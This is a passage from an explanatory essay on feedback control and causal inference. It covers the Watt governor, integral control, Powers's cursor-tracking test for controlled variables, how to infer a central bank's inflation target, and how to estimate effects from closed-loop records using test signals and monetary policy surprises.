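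Data from real cells partly support the model. In a well-known data set from Sachs and colleagues, cells treated with a drug of this kind had more active MEK and RAF, which a one-way chain from RAF to ERK cannot explain. But the data showed no detectable dependence between MEK and ERK, which neither the chain nor the feedback model predicts. The algorithm's reversed pattern also did not appear at the usual standard of evidence. Blom and Mooij claim only that unnoticed feedback could explain some of the reversed arrows that researchers have reported in protein data, not that their model is realistic.

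### The Watt governor

Weinberger's 2025 paper applies the same analysis to a device designed for control. A steam engine driving several looms slows down when someone connects another loom, unless it gets more steam. The Watt governor adjusts the steam supply automatically. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

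Weinberger argues that the governor cannot keep the engine at a constant speed under varying loads, although textbooks commonly say it does. The speed determines the angle of the arms, and the angle determines the valve opening. If the speed were the same under every load, the valve opening would be the same too, and a heavier load would get no extra steam.

A simplified governor with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. Let steam and load both stand for turning forces, measured in the same units, with the speed in revolutions per minute:

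steam = 50 + 5 × (100 − speed)

The speed stops changing only when steam equals load.

| Load | Steam | Settled speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 102 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 98 |
| 70 | 70 | 96 |

In the textbook equations for the real device, the settled speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the sum of the load and a constant. The constant weakens the speed's dependence on the load more than the square root does, though Weinberger attributes the weak dependence to the square root. Doubling the load would cut the speed by 29% without the constant, but by only about 5% if the constant were nine times the original load.

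The causal graphs resemble those of the bath. From moment to moment, they are

*load → rate of change of speed ← steam*

*speed → angle of the arms → steam*

Once the speed has settled, the graph is

*load → steam → angle of the arms → speed*

Weinberger's main point is the long-run causal arrow from load to steam. Without a governor, and if nobody touches the valve, the valve opening doesn't depend on the load. The governor creates that dependence. Weinberger calls this matching, as opposed to fixing, because the governor uses small changes in speed to adjust the supply of steam to the demand for it.

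Holding the speed fixed would therefore stop the governor from working. Suppose a powerful electric motor keeps the spindle at exactly 100 revolutions per minute. The arms no longer move, so when the load rises to 60, the steam stays at 50 and the motor has to supply the other 10.

Weinberger thinks physiology needs the same change of emphasis. Body temperature and blood pressure vary between sleep and exercise, and some physiologists, notably Peter Sterling, argue that the body adjusts them to meet changing needs. A treatment that forces such a quantity back to a standard value may provoke other responses that counteract it. Weinberger's example of matching is a busy road, which serves people's demand for travel. Widening the road often relieves congestion only until the easier journey attracts more drivers, so planners may do better to reduce demand, for instance by charging drivers at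 busy times.

Speed still mattered to mill owners, who wanted looms to run steadily. A governor that matched steam to load but let the speed fall by half would have been useless to them. Weinberger accepts that a narrow range of speeds is desirable, but objects to the view that keeping the speed in that range is all the governor does.

### Proportional and integral control

The governor is an example of proportional control, in which the control action changes in proportion to the current error. Changing the 5 in the simplified equation to 10 would halve the loss of speed under a heavier load, but no finite number would remove it. Returning to the same speed under every load requires integral control, in which the action also depends on the sum of past errors:

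steam = 5 × (100 − speed) + 0.5 × (sum of past errors)

Each second that the engine runs one revolution per minute too slow adds 1 to the sum, and each second that it runs one too fast subtracts 1. Suppose the engine has settled at 100 revolutions per minute with a load of 50, so the sum is 100. When the load rises to 60, the engine slows, and the sum grows for as long as the speed is below 100. The system can settle only when the sum stops changing, which requires the speed to be exactly 100 again. By then the sum has reached 120 and supplies all 60 units of steam. An average error of 1 revolution per minute for 20 seconds would raise the sum by that much.

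Cruise control in cars works this way, and so did Kennaway's first simulated controller. According to Weinberger, engineers first achieved this kind of control in the 1920s.

The two types also differ in whether they have a reference value. The simplified governor's equation has a 100 in it, which looks like one. But

steam = 0 + 5 × (110 − speed)

describes exactly the same governor, since both equations reduce to 550 − 5 × speed. Nothing in the machine makes 100 its target rather than 110. An engineer can adjust the linkage to get a particular speed at a particular load, but the target exists only in the engineer's plans. An integral controller keeps adjusting at every speed except one, so that speed is a property of the controller itself.

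Weinberger goes further and claims that the governor can match steam to load only because it lacks a built-in reference value. This is true of a device whose valve opening depends on the current speed alone. But an integral controller also ends up supplying exactly as much steam as the load requires, while returning the speed to its reference value of 100.

### The correlation between load and steam

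Suppose an analyst records readings from many engines after their speeds have settled. The load has a standard deviation of 10. Friction adds a random amount to the steam required, and the governor makes small errors in setting the valve. These two disturbances each have a standard deviation of 1. For the integral controller, assume that all variation in the recorded speed comes from the instrument.

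| Pair | Proportional control | Integral control |
|---|---|---|
| Load and steam | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Load and speed | −0.99 | 0 |
| Steam and speed | −0.995 | 0 |

An analyst who read the proportional column as cause and effect would conclude that steam slows the engine. Reading the integral column the same way, the analyst would conclude that neither steam nor load affects the speed. Both conclusions are wrong, for the same reasons as in the cooled house.

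The correlation between load and steam, by contrast, arises because load affects steam, not by chance or through a common cause. Although no shaft or pipe runs from the looms to the valve, connecting another loom makes the valve open further through its effect on the speed and the arms. An owner can therefore use the correlation to predict how much more steam a new loom will need. The same reasoning applies to Kennaway's first system, where PC found only a link between the disturbance and the control action. The resulting graph is wrong about direct influences from moment to moment, but the link is correct for the long run, although PC cannot determine its direction.

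This causal relation lasts only as long as the feedback loop that creates it. If the linkage between the arms and the valve breaks, the steam supply stops responding to the looms, and the owner's prediction will be wrong.

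## Finding out which variable is being controlled

A mill owner can look at a Watt governor and see that it responds to speed. Animals and central banks are harder to inspect, so an observer who suspects that one is controlling something has to work out which variable from the outside. Correlations are a poor guide because the controlled variable often correlates with nothing. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers, an American who applied control theory to psychology, described a test that uses this lack of correlation.

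### The test for the controlled variable

The tester guesses which variable the system controls, predicts how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, the tester looks for the action that opposed the disturbance, then tries other disturbances and tests rival guesses.

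Suppose a visitor to the cooled house brings in an electric heater that would normally warm the living room by 5 degrees. If the room stays at 22 °C and the cooling increases, something is probably controlling the temperature. The missing effect is evidence for a causal link here, although researchers usually take it as evidence against one. Kennaway likewise notes that in experiments on control systems, the lack of any response to an imposed change can suggest a causal connection. The visitor must already know that heaters warm rooms to make this inference, because the temperature would also stay at 22 °C after something irrelevant, such as watering the garden.

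To choose between two guesses about which variable is being controlled, a tester needs a disturbance that would lead to a different response under each guess. *Doing Research on Purpose*, a 2008 talk by the psychologist Richard Marken, gives the example of a person who tries to keep the size of a rectangle constant by adjusting its height while its width changes. "Size" could mean the area or the perimeter. Suppose the rectangle starts as a 10 cm square and its width grows to 16 cm. Someone who controls the area will reduce the height to 6.25 cm, and someone who controls the perimeter will reduce it to 4 cm. If the width grew only to 10.1 cm, both would choose a height of about 9.9 cm, and the tester could not tell which variable was being controlled.

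### Tracking a cursor

In Powers's experiments, a practised person watched a short bar of light (the cursor) on a screen and moved a hinged stick to keep it level with a row of dots. The cursor's position was the sum of the stick's position and a disturbance, which was a slowly changing random number from a computer. The person could detect the disturbance only by watching the cursor. A run typically lasted a minute.

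The cursor typically strayed from its reference position by about 2% of the full scale, while the stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. Marken reported similar figures from an online version of the task. These are the sizes of the correlations, ignoring their signs:

| Pair | 1978 experiments | Online version |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor and hand | Usually below 0.1 | 0.03 |
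| Cursor and disturbance | Usually below 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Disturbance and hand | Usually above 0.99 | 0.991 |

The pattern is the same as in Kennaway's simulations. The correlation between cursor and hand stays very low even when a harder disturbance makes people track badly.

Powers did not say how many people took part, and described the results as typical of any practised person. A few runs this precise are enough to show that people can control a cursor in this way, but not how much of everyday behaviour works the same way.

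Powers then put four cursors on the screen, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two in one direction and two in the other, and the person chose one to hold steady. To find out which, Powers calculated how much each cursor would have varied if the stick and the disturbance had been unrelated, and compared this with how much it did vary. The same calculation works for the cooled house. If the resident had varied the cooling just as much but without regard to the weather, the indoor temperature would have had a standard deviation of about 14.2 °C. The actual standard deviation was 1.41 °C, a tenth of that.

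A quantity can also stay steady only because it is linked to the controlled one, so Powers checked whether the person had to see it to keep it steady. Covering the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard stopped the person from controlling it, while covering the others made no difference.

People could also use the same stick to hold the difference between two cursors constant, or to keep three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 such variables, only one of which a person could control at a time. Someone keeping two cursors level with each other lets both move up and down, so a tester who considered only single cursors would find no control.

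### What a stimulus-and-response study measures

Many psychology experiments vary a stimulus and record the response. Powers warned that if the person or animal is controlling something, the stimulus may be a disturbance and the response may be the action that offsets it. The relation between stimulus and response then depends mainly on the surroundings.

Powers's example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When an insect moves 10 degrees to the right, the bird has to turn its head 10 degrees to the right to keep the insect in the centre of its view. An experimenter who plots one angle against the other will get a straight line with a slope of 1 for any bird that does this. The experimenter may mistake the line for a fact about the bird's nervous system, an error Powers called the behavioural illusion.

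The illusion is stronger when the action responds more strongly to error. If the action offsets 30 units for every unit of error that remains, it cancels 30/31 of the disturbance, or 97%. Powers estimated that most practised people responded at least this strongly. Someone who responded twice as strongly would cancel 98%, so the two people would look nearly identical in a stimulus-and-response study. The difference is easier to see when control is weak. Someone who offsets one unit per unit of error cancels half the disturbance, while someone who responds twice as strongly cancels two thirds.

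In another experiment, Powers changed the stick so that it moved the cursor up to three times as far near the edges of its range as in the middle. The curve relating hand position to disturbance changed to match, but most people didn't notice any difference. The shape of the curve therefore came from the computer's settings, although it would have looked like a property of the person.

Marken used the same disturbance twice within a session. The hand movements in the two periods correlated at 0.97, but the cursor movements correlated at only 0.03. If something about the cursor's movement simply triggered each hand movement, similar hand movements should have followed similar cursor movements. The cursor could still have affected the hand, because if the person acts like an integrating controller, errors that look unrelated from moment to moment can add up to nearly the same running total.

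In his book *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) writes that many experimental psychologists say they already know that behaviour is purposeful, but still design their experiments as if it were not. *You Say You Had a Revolution* (Marken, 2009) makes a similar complaint about cognitive psychology, which replaced the theories of behaviourism but kept its experimental methods.

The complaint is less fair to researchers who study movement, since many of them already model people as closed loops. They also learn about the person from the small errors that control doesn't remove. For example, the tracking study *Slower Visuomotor Corrections…* concluded that elderly people start correcting errors as quickly as younger people but make the corrections more slowly.

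*Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* comes close to Powers's method. It compares a model that controls a cursor's position with one that controls its velocity. If position is controlled, the cursor's average position and velocity should cluster around zero from trial to trial. If velocity is controlled, the cursor can drift away from the centre.

Powers also believed that in normal circumstances no experiment could prevent a response from affecting the stimulus. This is harder to accept, since pressing a key after hearing a short tone cannot change the tone. Tracking experiments cannot show how common such cases are, because their designers deliberately let the hand move the cursor.

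### Food, fly balls and shopping

Powers applied the same reasoning to animals that press a lever for food. Suppose an animal controls its food supply at 2 pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the animal has to press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it has to press 40 times. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the pressing should halve, and with two it should stop. Powers reported that observations matched these predictions, with a possible exception for very demanding schedules, where the effort itself might act as a disturbance. Most theories would predict that a well-fed animal presses less, so the proportional increase in pressing when each pellet takes more presses is more informative.

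Catching a ball is a less artificial case. Marken describes a 1995 study in which McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser fitted fielders with shoulder-mounted cameras. The ball followed a straight line in the camera's view, and they concluded that fielders run to keep that line straight. Later researchers tested a different disturbance by having dogs catch a Frisbee, and the line was no longer straight. They described it as a series of straight segments, but Marken thinks they should have rejected the hypothesis.

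Marken proposes instead that the catcher controls how fast the ball appears to rise and how far it moves to the side. A model built on this idea produced movements very close to those Peter McLeod and Nick Reed had measured in fielders at Oxford. Other variables might fit as well, so the next step would be to test fielders on a flight path for which the rival models predict different running paths.

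Marken also uses control to explain why people sometimes buy more of a food when its price rises. Suppose a shopper who prefers meat needs 2,000 calories a day and has £5 to spend. If 1,000 calories cost £1 as bread and £4 as meat, the shopper buys 1,000 calories of each. If the price of bread then rises to £1.50, the shopper can get 2,000 calories for £5 only by buying 1,200 calories of bread and 800 of meat. The shopper changes what they buy to keep calories and spending constant.

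### What is a central bank aiming at?

Economists often try to infer a central bank's aims from its actions. *The Illusion of Stabilization Policy?* (Green and Grossman, 1986) argued that this is unreliable. Between 1959 and 1972, American money growth tended to be high after high inflation and after low unemployment. Both correlations reversed between 1973 and 1984. Across the eight largest Western economies, the patterns varied widely and seemed unrelated to average inflation. Green and Grossman showed that a bank concerned only with inflation could produce any of these patterns, depending on the disturbances it faced.

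In a simplified example, inflation is roughly money growth plus the growth of velocity minus output growth. A central bank that wants 2% inflation normally sets money growth at 5%, because velocity is constant and output grows by 3%. As in Lucas's example, unemployment is 6% when inflation is as expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation. In the first year, a disturbance takes the bank by surprise. In the second, the bank knows what to expect and adjusts money growth to bring inflation back to 2%.

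| Disturbance | Inflation, year 1 | Unemployment, year 1 | Money growth, year 2 | Inflation, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| Velocity rises by 2%, then falls back | 4% | 5% | 7% | 2% |
| Output growth drops to 1% and stays there | 4% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The same bank seems to be feeding a boom when velocity rises temporarily and restraining one when output growth drops. Frequent temporary disturbances to demand would produce the American pattern from before 1973, and lasting changes in productivity growth would produce the later one. Green and Grossman suggested that the balance had shifted from the first kind of disturbance toward the second.

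The last column suggests looking at the results of policy instead. Rowe and Yetman (2001), in *Identifying A Policymaker's Target*, did this for the Bank of Canada. They likened the usual method to checking where a gun is pointing, and their own to checking where the bullets hit. Nick Rowe later wrote the blog post about Friedman's thermostat.

Suppose interest rates take eight quarters to affect inflation:

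*inflation in eight quarters = b × interest rate now + g × other news now + unpredictable error*

A bank that wants 2% inflation sets the interest rate so that the first two terms add up to 2. Inflation eight quarters later is then 2% plus the unpredictable error. Misses from the 2% target should therefore be uncorrelated with everything the bank knew when it set the rate, including the rate itself. If any of that information did predict the misses, the bank could have used it to avoid them.

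Rowe and Yetman used quarterly Canadian data from 1968 to early 2001. They tested whether past inflation, output growth, money growth and a short-term interest rate predicted how far core inflation, which excludes food, energy and indirect taxes, was from a constant target. The data rejected a single target for the whole period. They then let the target change at dates that the data determined:

| Period | Estimated target | Quarters | p-value |
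|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1982 | 8.12% | 47 | 0.59 |
| 1983 to early 1991 | 4.11% | 33 | 0.82 |
| Early 1991 to early 2001 | 1.61% | 40 | 0.74 |

The p-value is the probability of finding misses at least this predictable if the Bank was aiming at the estimated target. None of the three p-values is low enough to reject the target. The second change came at the end of March 1991, after the Bank and the government had announced inflation targets in February. Rowe and Yetman concluded that the Bank had "done exactly what it said it would do".

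The date of the change is good evidence for this. The p-values are weaker evidence, because the same test accepts a target of 8.12% for 1971 to 1982, and it is hard to believe that the Bank wanted inflation that high. With 19 restrictions to test on 33 to 47 readings, the method could easily miss some predictability. The result also depends on the assumed delay, because assuming too long a delay biases the test towards accepting the target and assuming too short a delay biases it towards rejecting the target.

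An earlier version, *Identifying Policy-makers' Objectives* (Rowe and Yetman, 2000), raises the same objection as Kareken and Solow, but to tests of whether past money growth helps to predict output.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A disturbance can be too strong for the controller. If the air conditioner can lower the temperature by at most 15 degrees, the house will reach 30 °C on a 45 °C day. A visitor who tested only on that day might conclude that the temperature wasn't being controlled, a mistake that tests on cooler days would correct.

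The speed of the disturbances also matters, so Powers kept them slow, with little variation faster than one cycle every five seconds. *Slower Visuomotor Corrections with Unchanged Latency are Consistent with Optimal Adaptation* explains that people cannot cancel a tracking disturbance perfectly because they do not know it in advance, react with a delay and make random errors. A central bank faces the same problem over much longer periods. If its interest rate takes eight quarters to work, it cannot offset a surprise that arrives next month, even if it is firmly committed to its inflation target.

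Several controllers can also act on the same variable. Suppose the house has two air conditioners, both set to 22 °C. If the visitor switches one off, the other works harder and the temperature barely changes, so each seems unnecessary when tested alone. The visitor has to switch off both to see the effect. A controller with several aims causes a different problem. Rowe and Yetman test one target at a time, and in some of their tests they accepted targets for output growth as well as for inflation. They took this as evidence that the Bank had also paid some attention to output.

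Finally, some quantities hardly change because they are inert. A deep cellar may stay at 12 °C through a heatwave because the surrounding earth warms very slowly. A tester who overestimated how much heat reaches the cellar would expect a rise, see none and suspect a hidden controller. To check, the tester can look for something that uses energy to oppose the heat, then interrupt it. If the cellar stays at 12 °C with all the power off, the tester has found no controller.

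Rowe and Yetman could not estimate how far Canadian inflation would have moved under a different Bank of Canada policy. Inflation that stayed steady because there were few disturbances would therefore pass their test as easily as inflation that the Bank had held steady.

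## Estimating an effect while the controller is running

We can have evidence that somebody is controlling inflation or a room's temperature without knowing how strongly the control action affects it. Switching the controller off would show this, but often isn't an option. A system may be unstable without its controller, as Enqvist explains in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, or stopping normal operation may be too expensive. The analyst then has to use data recorded while the controller was running.

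### What the resident's slips reveal

In the cooled house, two equations produced the records:

Y = D − C + e

C = D − y* + u

Cooling (C) and indoor temperature (Y) hardly correlate. But an analyst who also has the outdoor temperatures (D) can regress Y on both D and C, which finds the coefficients that best predict Y from them together. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* points out that this gives the true effects, 1 for outdoor temperature and −1 for cooling.

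The regression in effect compares mornings with the same outdoor temperature, on which the cooling differs only because of the resident's slips. Suppose it is 30 °C outside on two mornings, and the resident sets the cooling to 8 degrees on the first and to 9 by mistake on the second. Apart from the fluctuations in e, the house is a degree cooler on the second morning, and that difference is the effect of the extra degree of cooling.

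With n mornings of records, the standard error of the estimated cooling effect is about

sd(e) ÷ (sd(u) × √n)

where sd stands for standard deviation. If e and u both have a standard deviation of 1 °C, 100 mornings give a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate will usually fall between −1.2 and −0.8. If a more careful resident makes slips of only 0.1 °C, the standard error rises to 1.0, and the estimate could easily be 0 or −2. Getting back to 0.1 would take 10,000 mornings, or about 27 years. Better control leaves less to learn from.

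The careful resident's records do give one precise estimate, that of the sum of the two coefficients. Its standard error is only 0.01 after 100 mornings because the weather varies so much. The analyst can be confident that a degree of cooling offsets a degree of heat outside, but can't tell whether each changes the indoor temperature by one degree, by two or not at all.

The outdoor records also need to be accurate. Suppose the resident responds to the true outdoor temperature, but the analyst's thermometer has random errors of 1 °C, as large as the first resident's slips. The estimated effects shrink to about 0.5 and −0.5, however long the records are, because some apparent slips are now the resident's correct responses to outdoor temperatures that the analyst recorded wrongly. For the careful resident, errors of 0.1 °C would halve the estimates.

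### Rowe's objection

Nick Rowe denied that such a regression could work. In the passage that Washington Monthly reproduces, he argued that a skilled driver's pedal movements match the hills perfectly, so a regression cannot separate the effects of the two. With an unskilled driver, he thought, the regression would pick up only "the driver's forecast errors" and not the true relation between speed, pedal and hill.

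The first argument is correct and agrees with the formula, in which the standard error becomes infinite when sd(u) is zero. It also applies to some bad drivers. A driver who always presses the pedal a tenth too little for the slope controls the speed poorly, but the pedal and the slope are still perfectly correlated. The regression therefore works only if the driver's mistakes are erratic.

The second argument is correct only in some cases. The regression should use the driver's errors if they are unrelated to any other influence on the speed that the analyst has not recorded. Shalizi assumes this by making u and e independent.

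In the house, the assumption fails if the resident knows something the analyst does not. Suppose an oven warms the house by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the resident offsets this heat exactly, apart from slips of 0.1 °C. An analyst with no record of the oven would estimate a cooling effect of about −0.01. If the resident offset only half the oven's heat, the estimate would be about +0.92, and the air conditioner would seem to heat the house.

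Rowe is therefore right when the driver knows more than the analyst, which is probably true of most drivers and most central banks. Shalizi's regression suits cases where the analyst has all the information the controller uses, as with a machine that logs everything it responds to.

### When nobody has recorded the disturbance

A thermostat on the living-room wall offsets every disturbance that changes the indoor temperature, whether or not anyone has recorded it. With all quantities measured from their averages, let

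Y = D − θ × C

C = k × Y + r

The analyst wants to know θ, the number of degrees by which one unit of cooling lowers the temperature. D now includes every disturbance, and nobody has recorded it. The gain, k, is the number of units of cooling that the thermostat adds for each degree of warmth. Any part of the cooling that is not a response to the indoor temperature is r, which is independent of D. Solving the two equations together gives

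Y = (D − θr) ÷ (1 + θk)

C = (kD + r) ÷ (1 + θk)

The slope of a line fitted to Y and C is their covariance divided by the variance of C. With σD and σr for the standard deviations of D and r, that is

slope = (kσD² − θσr²) ÷ (k²σD² + σr²)

The difference between this slope and the true effect, −θ, is the closed-loop bias. In the table, θ is 1, k is 10 and σD is 1.

| Standard deviation of r | Slope of Y on C | Standard deviation of Y |
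|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3.2 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.45 | 0.91 |
| 100 | −0.99 | 9.1 |

The slope of 0.1 in the first row reflects how the thermostat is set, not the effect of cooling on the house. The thermostat adds 10 units of cooling per degree, so the records show a temperature 0.1 degrees higher for each extra unit of cooling. The correlation is perfect but has the wrong sign. By the 1970s, several engineers had noticed that correlation methods return the inverse of the controller in this way, as Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) recount in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*.

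In the other rows, the slope is a weighted average of 1/k and −θ, and the weight on −θ grows with r. Enqvist gives the corresponding formula for systems that respond over time, where the weights can differ between slow and fast variations. The regression estimate is close to the true effect only in the last row, where the indoor temperature varies nine times as much as it would without cooling.

### The added signal as an instrument

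An analyst who has a record of r can do better than drowning out the disturbance. Two more regressions show how the temperature and the cooling each change with r:

slope of Y on r = −θ ÷ (1 + θk)

slope of C on r = 1 ÷ (1 + θk)

Dividing the first by the second gives exactly −θ for any gain, however small r is, as long as r varies. In the example, adding one unit to r raises the cooling by only 1/11 of a unit, because the thermostat cuts back as the room cools. The temperature falls by 1/11 of a degree, so the ratio is −1.

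Statisticians call r an instrument, meaning a variable that changes the suspected cause, is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that cause. An engineer can create one by adding small random amounts to the cooling. Changing the thermostat's setting at random also works, because the thermostat adjusts the cooling in response to each change.

The ratio is exact only for unlimited data. With 100 independent readings, its standard error is about 0.11 if r has a standard deviation of 10, and about 1.1 if that standard deviation is 1. Tight control also makes the denominator small, and a weak signal makes the estimate of the denominator uncertain. If that estimate falls near zero, the ratio can be very large. For this reason, *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) notes that such estimators may have infinite variance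 in finite samples.

### Direct, indirect and joint methods

In engineering, system identification means building a model of a system from its records. Gustavsson and colleagues distinguished three ways to do this in a closed loop.

| Method | What the analyst does | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Predicts the output from past actions and outputs, as if there were no loop | A good model of the disturbance, and a delay somewhere in the loop |
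| Indirect | Estimates the test signal's effect on the output, then allows for the controller | The test signal and an exact description of the controller |
| Joint input–output | Estimates the test signal's effects on both output and action, then compares them | Usually the test signal |

The ratio above is a joint method. The indirect method starts from the same slope of Y on r, −1/11, but uses the known gain to solve the formula for that slope for θ. The correct gain of 10 gives θ = 1, but mistakenly using 9 would give 0.5, and using 10.5 would give 2. The result is this sensitive because the control is tight. Enqvist warns that any mistake about the controller reduces accuracy, including overlooking its maximum output.

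Direct methods need neither r nor the gain, but they need a delay, which the thermostat in the example lacks. Suppose instead that cooling set now affects the next temperature reading, still with θ = 1, and that the thermostat adds half a unit of cooling per degree. The disturbance has a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next, and the test signal is half as large as the disturbance. Regressing each temperature on the previous cooling gives only about a third of the true effect, because cooling tends to be high when the weather is hot, and hot weather will probably last until the next reading.

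The analyst can correct this bias by modelling how the disturbance persists. The current temperature and the cooling that produced it together reveal the current disturbance, so including both in the regression gives the correct coefficient of −1. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) analyses how the choice of disturbance model causes or prevents the bias. In one of Enqvist's examples, with 10,000 readings, a model that treated the disturbance as unpredictable gave a biased estimate, while a model that could describe the disturbance correctly gave an accurate one.

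When its model of the disturbance is right, the direct method is usually the most precise of the three, and it works however complicated the controller is. Joint methods are safer when the analyst has a good test signal but understands the disturbance poorly. The thesis *Closed-loop Identification* shows that most of the common methods are versions of one general method and differ in how they describe the unknowns, so the distinction matters less in theory than in practice.

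Effects are harder to estimate in nonlinear systems. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) applies the indirect approach to neural networks, using the external signal in place of noisy measurements. This reduces the bias from feedback but eliminates it only if the system is linear.

### Records that fit more than one answer

Sometimes no method works, because different systems would have produced the same records. Suppose a house keeps 80% of its excess warmth from one reading to the next, and each unit of cooling removes half a degree:

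next Y = 0.8 × Y − 0.5 × C + error

If the thermostat always sets C equal to Y, the records follow

next Y = 0.3 × Y + error

A house that kept 30% of its warmth and had a useless air conditioner would produce the same records, and so would a house that kept all its warmth and lost 0.7 degrees per unit of cooling. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example like this and note that knowing the thermostat's gain does not help.

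The analyst could estimate the effect of cooling by first working out from the thickness of the walls that the house keeps 80% of its warmth. The analyst could also change the thermostat's gain partway through. If the thermostat adds only 0.6 units of cooling per degree, the records follow next Y = 0.5 × Y + error, and the only values that fit both periods are 0.8 for the share of warmth kept and 0.5 for the effect of each unit of cooling. A slower thermostat, which responded to the previous reading instead of the current one, would also let the regression separate the house's own warmth from the effect of the cooling.

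Gustavsson and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of linear systems, adding an independent, sufficiently varied test signal to each control action is enough to estimate the effect of those actions, whatever linear feedback the controller uses. Without a test signal, switching between two suitably different controllers is enough if the system has as many outputs as control actions. A single controller can be enough if it is sufficiently complex or slow compared with the system, but the analyst cannot confirm this from the records alone, because the condition depends on the system's true complexity and several systems of different complexity may fit the records equally well.

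### Test signals that disturb operation little

A test signal moves the controlled variable, which the controller is meant to prevent. If that movement must stay within a given limit, good control can make the experiment more informative. Suppose the temperature in the thermostat example may vary with a standard deviation of at most 1. Without cooling, the weather alone causes that much variation. The thermostat reduces the weather's contribution to 0.09, so the test signal can cause nearly all the permitted variation. With a test signal that large, 100 readings give a standard error of about 0.1.

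Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975), in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*, showed that closed-loop experiments can be more accurate than open-loop ones when the output's variation is limited. In a follow-up the next year, they suggested, as a rule of thumb, controlling the output as tightly as possible and then adding a test signal until the output varies as much as it is allowed to. But designing the tightest controller requires the knowledge that the experiment is meant to provide.

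They tested the idea on the *Sea Swift*, a loaded supertanker of 255,000 tons, in the Indian Ocean. In one experiment, the rudder moved for 78 minutes while nobody corrected the ship's course. In the other, an autopilot held the course for 59 minutes while the experimenters added disturbances to the rudder. The two experiments gave similar models with comparable accuracy, but in the second, the variance of the ship's heading was a quarter as large and the variance of the rudder was about four times as large.

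They also modelled a metal ball rolling along a tilting bar. An open-loop experiment was impossible because the ball would soon have rolled off, so they kept the controller on and varied the ball's target position. The resulting model agreed with basic physics except for very slow movements.

Newer methods design the test signal during the experiment. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems with Output Perturbation Limits* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the user limit how far the test may push the output. At each step, the method updates its model of the system and calculates how much earlier test inputs will still affect the output. It then picks the input that would most improve the model without exceeding the limit. If no input qualifies, it adds no test input until the loop has recovered.

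The method worked well in simulations. But it uses its own estimates to predict how far an input will push the output, so the limit is least reliable at the start, when the estimates are worst. The survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) notes that researchers who model systems with machine learning have given little attention to designing inputs, although their methods often need a lot of data.

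### Monetary policy shocks

Most changes in a central bank's interest rate are responses to the economy. To measure the rate's effect, economists look for changes that are not such responses, which they call monetary policy shocks. Romer and Romer made an early attempt with the dates they took from the historical record. In 2004 they instead regressed the Fed's intended rate changes on its staff's forecasts of output and inflation, and treated the part that the forecasts did not explain as the shock. This resembles the regression for the house, with forecasts in place of the outdoor thermometer, and it has the same weakness. If the Fed responded to something that the forecasts did not include, that response is counted as part of the shock.

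Other economists use futures prices, which reflect what traders expect the Fed's interest rate to be. The change in these prices just after a Fed announcement measures how much the announcement surprised traders. The Fed's committee makes its decision an hour or two before announcing it, so it cannot be reacting to price movements around the announcement. Traders should also have accounted for all earlier public news. If so, the surprise is unrelated to the state of the economy and can serve as an instrument for the interest rate.

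Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi used surprises in this way in 2015. Their main results imply that a shock raising the Fed's rate by one percentage point lowers industrial production by about 2.2% after 18 months.

The main criticism is that the surprises are partly predictable. *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification* (Bauer and Swanson, 2022) reports that economic and financial data from before the announcements account for 10% to 40% of the variance of the surprises. Bauer and Swanson think traders underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to news. When the economy was strong, the Fed raised rates by more than traders expected, so the surprise included part of the Fed's response to the economy.

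If r responds even slightly to the disturbance, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the thermostat example, suppose r has the same standard deviation as the disturbance, and a tenth of r's variance is a response to the disturbance. The ratio is then −0.16 instead of −1. Similarly, if rate rises tend to come when output is about to grow anyway, they will seem to reduce output less than they do.

Bauer and Swanson removed the predictable part of each surprise. They also included the Fed chair's speeches, press conferences and testimony, which roughly doubled the number of announcements. The estimated effects on the economy were up to four times as large as those estimated with unadjusted surprises. Estimates for bond and share prices hardly changed, probably because those prices already reflected the earlier news.

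A rival explanation is that a surprise reveals what the Fed privately knows about the economy. Bauer and Swanson found that public forecasts from the private sector predicted the surprises as well as the Fed's internal forecasts did, which suggests that the Fed knew little that others did not. However, their correction removes only the Fed's responses to the data they included. If the Fed also responded to something else that affects output, the estimates would still be biased, as they were for the resident who knew about the oven.

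Bauer and Swanson also discuss Valerie Ramey's finding that estimates of monetary policy's effects are often poor in data from after about 1984, likely because the Fed began to set policy more systematically, which left smaller and less informative shocks. The careful resident's records have the same problem.

### What the variation costs

For the house, the table compares how many mornings an analyst with accurate outdoor temperatures would need to reach a standard error of 0.1.

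| Why the cooling varies at a given outdoor temperature | Mornings needed | Standard deviation of indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| A careful resident's slips of 0.1 °C | 10,000 | 1.0 °C |
| A careless resident's slips of 1 °C | 100 | 1.4 °C |
| A careful resident who adds or subtracts 1 degree by tossing a coin | About 100 | 1.4 °C |
| A coin toss between settings 10 degrees above and below average, whatever the weather | A handful | 14 °C |

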